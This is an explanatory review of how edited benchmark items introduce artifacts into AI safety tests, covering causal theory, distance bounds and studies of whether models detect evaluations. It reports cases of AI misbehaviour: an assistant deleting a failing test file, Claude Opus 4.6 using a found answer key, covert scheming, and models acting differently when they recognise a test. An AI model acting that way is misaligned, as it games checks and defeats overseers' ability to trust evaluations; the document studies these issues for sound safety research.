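# Artifacts in AI Safety Tests Built by Editing Clean Items

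## What constructed test items are and how they can mislead

An AI safety test gives a model a set of prompts or tasks and records, for example, whether it helps with a dangerous request, treats two patients alike, admits ignorance, or cheats on a programming job. Researchers call the set and its scoring rule a benchmark. Many benchmark authors make their items by editing ordinary material, such as an exam question or working software, rather than collecting items from real use. They change the material until it presents the situation they want to test. These edits can leave traces that a model may react to.

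Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 40.7% used at least some constructed tasks, which include tasks written from scratch as well as edited ones. The review was concerned with construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about what it is meant to measure. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% covered only risks their designers had specified in advance.

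A *clean item* is the ordinary prompt, task or transcript from which an evaluator starts. A *constructed item* is an edited or rewritten version of it. A *natural case* is an instance of the same situation that arose in real use. For a coding assistant, the clean item might be a programming task with correct automatic tests, and the constructed item would be the same task with one test deliberately made wrong. A natural case would be one in which a company's own tests contain a mistake and the assistant has to cope with it. Comparing constructed items with clean ones measures the effect of the edit, but natural cases are needed to find out whether the result carries over to real use. Only 31.2% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting.

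### Why evaluators edit clean items

Real failures are rare and take a lot of work to find. For *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark about errors in scientific peer reviews, two experts checked 1,161 real conference reviews against the submitted papers. They found 20 hallucinations (fluent statements with no basis in the source), or about one for every 58 reviews.

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, give much the same reasons for planting errors in sound text: natural errors are infrequent and unpredictable, vary from model to model, and are costly to label. Their benchmark holds about 42,000 pairs of sound and corrupted texts. Because the evaluators planted each error, they know exactly which words are wrong. *CatchBench* (2026) concerns failures of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps, often with software tools. It uses planted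 faults because labelled examples of such failures do not exist in large numbers.

A fixed set of constructed items also makes models comparable, since every model faces the same problems rather than each failing in different places. Pairing a clean item with an edited version is also meant to show what causes a model's answer to change. If the model answers the two versions differently, and they differ in only one feature, then that feature caused the different answers. But editing one feature of a text usually changes others as well.

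### Four kinds of edit

The simplest edit swaps an attribute. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) wanted to know whether classifiers of toxic comments react to the mere mention of a religion. They gave a language model an internet comment about headscarves and Muslim women and told it to make the comment not about Muslims. It returned a comment about yarmulkes and Jewish men. The *target edit*, the change the evaluator intends, was religion, but the model also changed the sex of the people described.

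Other evaluators insert a cue. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions from existing exams, such as a line reporting that an expert favours a particular answer. The question and its correct answer stayed the same, so if the model's choice shifts, the hint is the likely cause.

A third method deletes or contradicts information that the task requires. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for programming tasks so that they contradicted the written specification. In what they call a one-off edit, a test that had required a function to return 4 for the input 2 required 5 instead. In their conflicting edit, they kept the old test and added one that contradicted it. They told the models to put the specification first, so any solution that passes the tests has violated that instruction. An example of deletion is PsiloQA, a benchmark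 that Belikova and Rykov (2026) survey in *Mycelium*. It withholds the passage needed to answer a question, which makes an invented answer more likely.

Finally, an evaluator can rewrite a whole request. A question about how a pin-tumbler lock works might become a question about getting through a neighbour's front door unnoticed. Yu and colleagues describe programs that do this automatically, turning seed prompts into increasingly complex variants. A rewrite may keep little of the original wording, which makes it hard to devise a fair *neutral edit*, a control edit of similar size that should not change the right answer.

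Belikova and Rykov distinguish synthetic benchmarks from semi-natural ones. In a synthetic benchmark, the evaluator plants an error and tests whether a model or detector can find it. In a semi-natural benchmark, the evaluator arranges the conditions, but the model makes the error itself. Most of the tests just described are semi-natural, since they record a model's real behaviour in response to an artificial prompt. That behaviour can still be unrepresentative, and Belikova and Rykov warn that such benchmarks over-represent whatever failures the arranged conditions provoke.

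### The behaviours under test

*Refusal* means declining a request, which evaluators want when the request is harmful. *Over-refusal* means declining a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. Evaluators need to measure both, since a model that declines everything has a perfect refusal rate. Even then, the refusal rate is only a rough measure of harm. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of hateful ones. Yu and colleagues multiplied the share of each kind that the model didn't refuse by how often that kind appears in a collection of real chatbot conversations. The estimated exposure was about six times as high for hateful content, although the refusal rates were similar.

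In these tests, *bias* means treating a person differently when only their group has changed. Evaluators often report it as a *flip rate*, the share of items on which the answer changes after an edit. *Honesty* concerns whether a model's statements, including those about its own work, match the information it has. *Abstention* is declining to answer for lack of information, whereas refusal is declining because of harm. Evaluators must judge how much credit abstention deserves. Qiu and colleagues give one point for a correct verdict, none for a wrong one and half for "uncertain", so on a balanced set a model that always abstains scores the same as one that guesses.

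*Reward hacking* is getting the score without doing the task. Zhong and colleagues cite a developer whose assistant responded to failing tests by deleting the test file instead of fixing the bug. A model that writes out its steps before answering shows *faithful reasoning* if those steps mention the factors that affected its answer. Young takes the items on which a hint changed the model's answer and checks whether the written steps acknowledge the hint. Without a planted cause, an evaluator would seldom know what the steps should have mentioned.

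### Artifacts, and which way they push

An *artifact* is a feature that editing introduces into a test item and that natural cases have less often or not at all. Some artifacts are errors that break the item. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of models rewarded for misbehaving, reuses the ImpossibleBench tasks built from SWE-bench, a collection of software-repair problems. It leaves out 54 of the 348 one-off tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones because the edited test file would not compile, stopped with an error on loading, or lacked another file it needed. Zhong and colleagues had screened their edits by confirming that each altered test failed both with the known correct solution and with no solution. A file that cannot run fails both times, so this screen would let it through.

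Other artifacts leave the item working but make it recognisable as constructed. In one form of *CatchBench*, the planted fault broke a regularity that held in the clean runs, and a simple baseline that looked only for signs of construction found the fault every time. A detector could therefore score perfectly on that form without using any information about what makes something a fault.

A test *overstates safety* when it shows more safe behaviour than natural cases would, and *understates safety* when it shows less. The broken test files probably make the benchmark overstate safety, because a model inclined to cheat has fewer ways to make a broken test pass, and the benchmark then records no cheating. Blunt wording can have the same effect. If a rewritten request is more explicit about its criminal purpose than real wrongdoers' requests are, a model may refuse it but still help with the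 guarded versions people actually send.

An edit can also cause the opposite error, making a model look worse than it is. Suppose a swap of names leaves a woman referred to as "he". If the model's answer changes because the passage has become confusing, the evaluator records bias that may not exist. A neutral edit helps detect this. If replacing an irrelevant word flips nearly as many answers, most of the flips have little to do with gender. The direction of the error also depends on the behaviour being tested. Alarming vocabulary can make a model look reliably cautious on harmful requests but needlessly obstructive on harmless ones.

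### Detecting the difference

Researchers test whether constructed items differ recognisably from natural ones by training or prompting a classifier to separate them. They usually report its success as *AUROC*, the chance that it scores a random constructed item above a random natural one. For example, three constructed and three natural items can be matched in nine pairs, each with one item of each kind. If the classifier gives the constructed item the higher score in eight of them, the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC does not depend on the cut-off score for calling an item constructed.

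The classifier's input can be either the text or the model's internal activations, which are the long lists of numbers a language model produces as it processes text. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on these activations. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. If a probe can separate tests from real use, the activations contain the distinction in an easily readable form, but the model may not use it when choosing what to do.

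*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use, whether or not the model says so or acts on it. Artifacts are one possible source of this ability, but they can also distort a result when the model has not recognised the test, for example if a mismatched pronoun confuses it.

### Earlier work on edited text, 2018–2022

Researchers in language processing met these problems before today's chatbots existed. Their standard case was natural language inference, in which a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. To build large datasets, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

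Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, it should have done little better than always choosing the most common label, which is right for 34% of SNLI, one of the main datasets. It was right for 67%, because the workers who wrote the hypotheses had taken shortcuts. To contradict a premise, they added "nobody" or "never", or described the people in it as sleeping. To write something merely possible, they added a purpose or a cause. The best of three systems that used both premise and hypothesis scored 86.5% overall but 72.7% on the items that the classifier got wrong. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study in which hypothesis-only models beat the most-common-label baseline on six of ten datasets.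 These artifacts gave away the correct answer, but in a safety test the more worrying artifacts are often those that reveal that the item is a test.

Two groups then proposed careful editing as the remedy. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to revise film reviews so that praise became criticism or the reverse, with no unnecessary changes. One neural network trained on the original reviews scored 79.3% on originals and 55.7% on revisions. Training on both sets largely closed the gap. But the revisions had recognisable traits of their own, and BERT, a language model of the period, could tell them from the originals 77.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. On the paper's inference data, BERT scored within about three points of the baseline of always choosing the more common class.

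For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small changes to test items from ten datasets, typically so that the right answer changed. For example, a caption about two dogs became one about three. Because the edits were small, any artifacts in the originals remained but no longer pointed to the right answer. Scores fell by up to 25%. Gardner and colleagues acknowledged that a contrast set can reveal a model's faults but cannot confirm that the model is sound, because nobody can write every relevant variation. Safety tests built from edits have the same limit.

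*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) showed that when editors change only some of the features that matter, a system trained on their edits learns to neglect the others. In the paper's example, the premise describes two children eating pizza, and an editor can make the hypothesis false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". A system trained only on the first kind of edit learns to rely on verbs and neglects numbers.

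They also worked this out in a small mathematical model. Each example has a label *y*, either +1 or −1, and two groups of features. The robust features keep their relation to the label everywhere, and their average is *yμ*ᵣ. The spurious features also track the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. An ideal edit flips the label, moves the robust features to the average of the opposite class and leaves the spurious ones alone. In the combined data the spurious features then occur equally with both labels, and a fitted linear model gives them zero weight. But if editors move only some of the robust features, the untouched ones occur equally with both labels too, and the model discards them as well. With the features scaled to unit variance and both averages to length one, partial editing gives a larger error than no editing whenever

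‖*μ*ᵣ₁‖² < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.767,

where *μ*ᵣ₁ is the part of the average that belongs to the edited features. Editors who capture less than about 77% of the squared signal do harm.

The crowd workers' edits showed the same pattern. Joshi and He sorted the natural language inference edits from Kaushik and colleagues by type and found that 2,760 replaced a phrase but only 200 changed a negation. A model trained on pairs whose edits only inserted words reached 79.3% accuracy on other insertions but 55.0% on negations, while a model trained on the same number of unedited examples reached 69.3% on negations. The editing also strengthened an old artifact, since negation words appeared with the contradiction label more often in the edited data than before.

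These experiments concerned training data for much smaller models, so the percentages do not transfer to present safety tests, but the difficulty does. An evaluator who always signals harmful intent with the same few phrases tests a model's response to those phrases rather than to the intent itself. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) allowed larger edits because minimal ones gave simplistic results, and the resulting text was more varied and natural. However, a larger edit introduces more differences that could explain a change in the model's answer.

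## Theory: why an edit changes more than its target

An evaluator can change a patient's gender in a medical question only by changing the words that convey it. The new words may also be rarer, shorter or richer in associations, and a model may respond to any of these differences. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) calls every such edit a *compound treatment*, a term from epidemiology, because it changes the variable of interest and the wording together.

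Randomisation is the usual protection against confounding in medical trials, but it does not separate the effect of an edit's target from the effects of the edit's other changes. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) points out that researchers can assign texts at random but cannot directly manipulate the underlying attributes they want to study.

### One variable, many wordings

Epidemiologists met this problem with questions such as how preventing obesity affects health. *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011) uses that example because there are many ways to prevent obesity, and exercise and surgery need not have the same effect on survival. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, consider an operation that several surgeons perform. They write *Y*ⱼ(*a*, *k*) for the outcome that person *j* would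 have under treatment *a*, delivered in version *k*. *Treatment variation irrelevance* is the assumption that

*Y*ⱼ(*a*, *k*) = *Y*ⱼ(*a*, *k*′) for every person *j*, every treatment *a* and any two versions *k* and *k*′.

In a bias test, *j* is the test item, *a* is the patient's gender, *k* is the wording and *Y* is the model's answer. The assumption holds if the model gives the same answer whichever wording identifies the patient as a woman.

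Suppose the assumption fails. Changing the pronouns from male to female might lower the share of patients whom a model refers to a specialist by 2 points, while changing the first name lowers it by 7, perhaps because names also suggest age and class. There is then no single "effect of gender". An evaluator who reports one anyway is, in the words of *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes*, "comparing different treatments under the same label". VanderWeele and Hernan add that the assumption can hold for one outcome and fail for another. For example, a change of wording might alter the length of a model's answers but not how often it refuses.

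Yang and colleagues list three remedies from the causal literature. An evaluator can define the edit so narrowly that it has only one version, such as replacing "he" with "she", and draw a conclusion about that replacement rather than about gender. They can repeat the test in many wordings and show that the result is stable. Or they can accept that the versions differ and estimate an average effect across them. VanderWeele and Hernan defend such averages on practical grounds, since a patient who cannot choose the surgeon needs to know how the operation turns out across surgeons. But the average depends on how much weight each version gets. If 90% of real medical notes convey gender by pronouns and 10% by first names, the average effect in the invented example is 2.5 points, whereas a benchmark that swapped only names would give 7 points.

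Some theorists deny that a cause needs a specified manipulation. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* defends this view, treating manipulations as convenient ways to investigate causal relations that exist without them. On this view, sex counts as a cause because other things, such as height, respond to it. By the same reasoning, a model's internal representation of a patient's gender could have a definite effect on the model's answer even if every available edit also changed something else. That may be right, but a single edit still would not reveal the effect to an evaluator who can only edit prompts.

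The evaluator also has to decide how much of the accompanying language to include in the measurement. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) distinguishes an attribute's *isolated effect*, with the rest of the text kept the same on average, from its *natural effect*, which includes the effect of the language that usually comes with it. In the paper's example, machine-written texts that contain false statements may also be inflammatory, so readers may be reacting to the tone.

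A bias test normally aims to measure the isolated effect. A refusal test often needs something closer to the natural effect, because the model will face real requests, and people who plan harm may also phrase theirs differently. Adding a criminal purpose to an otherwise unchanged question does not reproduce any such differences. Measuring the isolated effect requires what Lin and colleagues call overlap, meaning that the rest of the text must be compatible with either value of the attribute. Some texts do not meet this requirement. For example, changing the pronouns in a note about a pregnancy does not produce an ordinary note about a man.

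### Dividing the measured change

The change in behaviour between a clean item and a constructed one has up to three parts: the effects of the target, the wording, and recognising a test. The last two have counterparts in medicine, namely hidden versions of a treatment and Hawthorne effects, in which taking part in a study itself changes people's outcomes. *Counterfactual prediction from machine learning models* lists both among the things a standard causal assumption rules out.

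The invented figures below show how an evaluator could separate the parts. The clean item is a harmless chemistry question. The target edit adds a sentence stating a criminal purpose, and the neutral edit adds one of the same length stating a harmless purpose. The evaluator places an item in a realistic conversation to make it look less like a test.

| Version of the question | Share refused |
|---|---|
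| Clean | 5% |
| Harmless purpose added | 9% |
| Harmless purpose added, in a realistic conversation | 9% |
| Criminal purpose added, in a realistic conversation | 62% |
| Criminal purpose added (the benchmark item) | 80% |

Refusals rise by 75 points from the clean question to the benchmark item (80 − 5). The neutral edit adds 4 of these points (9 − 5), which estimates the effect of the wording. Replacing the harmless purpose with the criminal one in the realistic conversation adds 53 (62 − 9), which is the effect of the target. The remaining 18 (80 − 62) appear only when the criminal request stands alone and looks like a test. An evaluator with only the clean and benchmark items would attribute all 75 points to criminal intent, and one who added only the neutral edit would still attribute 71 to it. If the realistic conversation resembles real use, the benchmark overstates safety by 18 points.

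The parts add up because each comparison starts where another ends, but they may still be mislabeled. If clumsy wording matters only when a request is already suspicious, the neutral edit will miss that effect and the evaluator will attribute it to the target. A model can also answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so Yang and colleagues resample the unchanged prompt. They also compare the target edit with two neutral ones: a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text, and a fixed, irrelevant sentence placed in front. Their experiments show that ruling out chance is not enough to attribute a change to the target.

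Flip rates cannot be divided in this way because they count changes in both directions together. Suppose a gender swap makes a model start recommending treatment for 7% of patients and stop recommending it for another 7%. The flip rate is 14%, but the treatment rate is unchanged. A paraphrase might produce the same flip rate by changing the recommendations for different patients. For a test of bias against one group, Yang and colleagues recommend estimating the signed shift in the model's output.

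Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, give a formal measure of the gap between test-like and ordinary contexts. For a behaviour *P* and a task *x*, it is

ED(*x*) = *P*_T(*x*) − *P*_D(*x*),

where *P*_T is the rate of the behaviour when the task appears in contexts typical of tests, and *P*_D is the rate in contexts typical of deployment, or real use. The scoring rule must treat the same response alike in both. In their worked example, a model schemes (acts covertly against its instructions) in 5% of test runs, and the safety claim is that it does so in at most 10% of real ones. If other evidence puts ED at −20 points, the rate in use is 25% and the claim is false.

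Averaging over more items of both kinds does not reveal the gap. Vishwarupe and colleagues compare a model that always shows a behaviour in test-like contexts and never in ordinary ones with a model that shows it half the time everywhere. Both score 50% on an even mixture of contexts, but the gap is 100 points for the first model and zero for the second. Some tasks, such as competitive benchmarks, exist only as tests, so the evaluator has no ordinary context to compare with and cannot determine the gap.

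A model can behave differently across contexts for reasons other than recognising a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models' sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) depended on whether the user's message was phrased as a question. Changing the recognition itself gives better evidence of whether it affects behaviour. They also cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased its covert misbehaviour. Checking a model's output for remarks about being tested is less reliable. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) concerns models whose internal recognition of a test does not cause them to mention it in their output.

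### How detectability limits distortion

An evaluator who cannot measure behaviour in real use can still limit the possible error by asking how far the constructed items differ from natural ones. The relevant measure is *total variation distance*, or TV. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of item *x* among constructed items and *q*(*x*) its probability among natural ones, then

TV = ½ Σ |*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)|.

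The total variation distance between two collections is the largest difference, across all possible features, in the share of items that have the feature. It runs from 0 for identical collections to 1 for collections with no items in common.

For example, suppose harmful requests come in only three styles. Constructed items are 60% blunt, 30% plain and 10% guarded, while natural ones are 20% blunt, 30% plain and 50% guarded. TV is then ½ (0.4 + 0 + 0.4) = 0.4.

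Let *φ*(*x*) be the probability that a model refuses item *x*. The gap between its refusal rates on constructed and natural items is

Σ *φ*(*x*) [*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)].

Since *φ* lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when the model refuses every item that is more common in the constructed collection and answers every item that is more common in the natural one. Only the positive differences then remain, and they add up to TV. So any behaviour rate can differ between the collections by at most TV. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) applies the same inequality to software that tries to detect AI-written essays.

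The inequality also covers classifiers, if *φ*(*x*) is instead the probability of labelling an item "constructed". Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: constructed items labelled correctly and natural items labelled correctly. It equals ½ plus half the gap in *φ* between the collections, so the best possible classifier has a balanced accuracy of

(1 + TV) / 2.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives the equivalent result that the smallest possible error is (1 − TV)/2.

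In the three-style example, the best classifier labels blunt requests as constructed and guarded ones as natural, and it guesses on plain ones. It is right 70% of the time. If a model refuses every blunt request, half of the plain ones and none of the guarded ones, it refuses 75% of the constructed items and 35% of the natural ones, which is the full 40-point gap. A model that refuses 80% of each style has no gap, although the items are just as easy to tell apart.

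If the best possible classifier reaches 75% accuracy, TV is 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5, so the behaviour rates may differ by anything from 0 to 50 points. A refusal rate of 90% on the benchmark is therefore compatible with anything from 40% to 100% on natural cases. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, makes the same point about accuracy: shifts of equal TV can lower or raise it, depending on whether they move items into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes. The bound is rarely reached on benchmark data, because shifts seldom line up exactly with a model's mistakes. This is less reassuring for safety tests, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test is responding to the same distinction that the classifier draws.

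Comparisons between models are less reliable than scores for a single model. *MMLA* (2026), a paper on adaptive learning systems, proves that the error in a measured difference between two options can be up to twice the error bound for one option. If the total variation distance (TV) between synthetic and real items is 0.1, each model's refusal rate can shift by up to 10 percentage points in real use, so a lead of less than 20 points can reverse. Adding more synthetic items does not remove this error.

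Many detection studies report AUROC instead of accuracy, and an evaluator can calculate a lower bound on TV from it. At any cut-off, a classifier flags a larger share of constructed items than of natural items by at most TV. This limits the area under the curve and gives TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUROC)). An AUROC of 0.9 implies a TV of at least 0.55.

These conversions give minimums because the classifier an evaluator trains may not be the best possible. If a classifier reaches 75% accuracy, TV is at least 0.5, and the gap could exceed 50 points. An accuracy of 52% proves only that TV is at least 0.04, and a better classifier might reach 90%. Garland warns that such a near-chance result is not evidence of a small TV unless there is reason to think the classifier is close to the best possible. A simple word-counting classifier is not, since a large language model can notice an implausible plot or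 a missing file history. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) is more hopeful about repeated failure, suggesting that if no classifier gives a large minimum, the two collections are probably similar. How much this is worth depends on how strong the classifiers were.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, starts instead from everything the model can observe. If *I* is the information these observations carry about whether the setting is a test or real use, the TV between the model's behaviour in the two settings is at most √(2*I*). When *I* is zero, the behaviour must be the same in both. But the bound guarantees a gap of at most 10 points only if *I* is no more than 0.005 nats (the natural unit of information), which is under 1% of what would identify the setting with certainty.

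For all these bounds, isolating the artifacts requires comparing constructed harmful items with natural harmful ones, and constructed harmless items with natural harmless ones. Most real conversations are harmless, so a classifier could separate constructed harmful requests from ordinary chatbot traffic almost perfectly by detecting harm. A high score would then be little evidence of artifacts, and a safe model should show a large gap in refusals between the two. Garland's bounds also apply to one task at a time. An evaluator who pools all harmful requests may miss artifacts that differ by topic. If constructed fraud requests are too blunt and constructed drug requests too guarded, the pooled collection can still have about the right share of blunt requests.

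### How an artifact reaches the score

The bounds limit the size of an error but not its direction, which depends on how the artifact affects the score. One route is a cue that triggers a trained response. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, analyse a classifier that has learned to rely on a *shortcut*, a feature that went with a label in training but has no necessary connection to it. They assume that, once the label is known, the shortcut is independent of the content that matters. The classifier's log-odds for the label are then the log-odds that the content justifies, plus

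*λ*(*s*) = log [ *P*(*s* | label present) / *P*(*s* | label absent) ],

where *s* is the value of the shortcut and both probabilities come from the training data.

By the same reasoning, if a phrase occurred in 8% of the training requests that a model learned to refuse and in 2% of those it learned to answer, the phrase multiplies the odds of refusal by four. A request with a 20% chance of refusal based on its content alone now has a 50% chance, and one at 50% rises to 80%. If evaluators use the phrase more often than real users do, the benchmark overstates both the model's safety on harmful requests and its over-refusal of harmless ones. A reassuring cue, such as the tidy phrasing of a textbook exercise, makes the benchmark understate both.

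An edit can also make an item look like a test, and the model may act on that. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a toy world in which an agent must cross a bridge over lava. Guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts but in only half of the layouts used afterwards. One imagined agent needs the guardrails to find its way and fails by accident without them. Another takes a dangerous shortcut to save steps whenever the guardrails are missing. Both behave safely in every test, so the test overstates their safety whether their dependence on the guardrails is accidental or strategic.

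Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred from the form of the questions that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it. An evaluator who counted this as cheating would understate the model's honesty on ordinary research, where no answer key exists. Similarly, a model that thinks a scenario is fictional may do things to the people in it that it would not do to real people.

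Sometimes the edit changes the correct answer while the scoring stays the same. If a patient's sex is relevant to the diagnosis, a model that changes its answer after a gender swap is right, but the benchmark records bias and understates safety. The same happens when a rewritten request turns out harmless and the evaluator counts a helpful reply as a failure to refuse. It also happens when a deleted fact can still be worked out and a correct answer counts as a failure to abstain, which gives undeserved credit to a model that always abstains. Neutral edits, which serve as the control, can cause the opposite error. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a clinical note can shift its emphasis or make the patient seem less reliable. This increases the effect measured in the control, so a real bias may no longer stand out against it and the test may overstate safety.

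Selection can distort a score even when every item is sound. Some evaluators make a benchmark harder by keeping only the items that an existing model failed. Suppose two models each fail 100 of 1,000 candidate items, with 20 failures in common. If the evaluator keeps the first model's 100 failures, that model fails every remaining item and the second fails 20%, although they were equally safe on the candidates. Selection therefore understates the safety of the model used as the filter, and probably that of its close relatives, and a later model can appear safer than them without being so. Discarding items that trusted models failed, on the assumption that the items must be faulty, overstates safety instead.

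Keeping only the items that a model fails also raises the share of items with editing mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate items have a wrong answer key, so that the correct response counts as a failure. A good model fails all 50 and, say, 38 of the 950 sound items. The evaluator keeps these 88 items, and 57% of them are faulty, compared with 5% of the candidates.

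## Detection studies: can constructed items be told from real ones?

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to sort 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources into tests and real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the highest AUROC among nine leading models was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives the corresponding human figure as about 0.92. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the cues, which included vocabulary specific to evaluations, tools for submitting an answer, and unusually formal exchanges.

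By the formula given earlier, an AUROC of 0.95 implies a total variation distance of at least 0.68, so a model's refusal rate could differ by 68 points or more between the two collections. But artifacts account for only part of that distance, since benchmark items and real requests also differ in topic and purpose.

Li and colleagues rebuilt the test with newer material, collecting 413 transcripts from 29 benchmarks and 333 from sources they counted as real use, such as shared chatbot conversations and programmers' sessions with coding agents. The model under study, called the judge, reads a transcript and answers up to five questions about it. One question is whether the requester already seems to know what a good response would look like. If three of five answers point to a test, the transcript scores 0.6.

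Needham and colleagues asked every model the same five questions, which they chose for their performance and cost on GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues instead calibrated the questions to each model. Using a fifth of the transcripts, they tried every combination of up to five questions from a list of 20 and kept the one that best separated tests from real use. Among the six models they examined most closely, this raised AUROC by up to 0.08 for three and not at all for the other three, so a fixed set of questions underrates some models but not others.

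AUROC across 12 judges ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. The most recent models in the study date from March 2026, so current models may well do better.

The transcripts of real use posed a separate problem because an AI model had written half of each conversation. Li and colleagues had six models judge coding sessions generated by each of the six. Every judge rated the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and the identity of the generating model explained 11.25% of the variance in scores. When they discarded the original replies and had each judge answer the users' first messages itself, the ranking reversed, and the requests from Opus 4.5's users looked the most like tests. This showed that Opus 4.5's replies, rather than its users'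 requests, had made the sessions look real. An evaluator who compares constructed transcripts by one model with natural transcripts by another may therefore be detecting the difference between the models.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. The real-use collection contains 20 prompts that people wrote for Anthropic in order to provoke harmful replies, and both collections include items from the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark. A judge that calls such items in the real-use collection tests is arguably right but is marked wrong, so the reported scores may be slightly too low.

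The answer also depends on how the question defines a test. When GPT-5.4 judged transcripts from software-repair tasks and GDPval, a benchmark of office work, it almost never thought the likely motive was to measure performance. Asked whether the same transcripts came from a benchmark, it said yes more than 89% of the time. Both answers are reasonable, since a benchmark can consist of practical work. But a model that behaves differently only when it thinks someone is measuring its performance might treat these tasks as ordinary.

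Asking a model about tests may make it suspicious. This changes AUROC if suspicion rises more for ambiguous transcripts, but not if it rises equally for all of them. A model could also answer dishonestly, which neither study tested. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on spontaneous recognition, reasoning that a model that fails to recognize a test when asked is unlikely to recognize it unasked. Some researchers avoid the question by having a judge compare a test transcript with a real one and choose the more realistic, which gives a *realism win rate*.

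Counting a model's unprompted remarks about being tested can make test recognition look rarer when asking the model directly shows that it has become more common. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AI Security Institute results for two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the older Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares such remarks on safety tests with those on deployment prompts, but warns that their absence is not evidence that a model is unaware. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) points out that asking the model directly detects recognition that it does not state.

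### Reading recognition from activations

Linear probes use a model's activations, so researchers don't have to ask the model whether a prompt is a test. Nguyen and colleagues built one for Llama-3.3-70B from pairs of short exchanges. In each pair, a user asked a question, such as whether the model was aware of being evaluated, and the two versions differed only in whether the answer was yes or no. The researchers averaged the model's activations for each version and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in activation space, and a new prompt's score is how far its activations lie along that direction.

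Nguyen and colleagues tested the probe on a standard set of 400 items labelled as testing or real use. Its AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length and 0.598 for one that counted special characters. They concluded that the probe had detected meaningful features of evaluation rather than superficial ones.

Those two controls were too weak to support that conclusion. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) reports that a classifier trained on simple word counts from the same 400 items scored 0.993. The testing items are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the others are real user requests, so words such as "choice" are almost enough to identify the label. Length alone scored 0.595, close to the earlier figure. Noël does not infer that the probe merely responds to vocabulary, because the word classifier was trained on labelled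 items from this set and the probe was not. But almost anything correlated with format would score well on these items, so a high score is weak evidence that a model represents being in a test.

Noël also built 36 such probes for the same tasks by pairing each of six sentences announcing an evaluation with each of six suggesting real use. Across four Qwen models of different sizes, the correlation between model size and probe score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the sentences. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether larger models score higher, and both of their results fall inside that range. As a control, Noël scrambled the labels that gave one published probe its meaning. The scrambled versions still reached 70% to 116% of the published margin over guessing. One reason is that researchers report the score from the best of dozens of layers, and the best of many meaningless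 scores can be fairly high.

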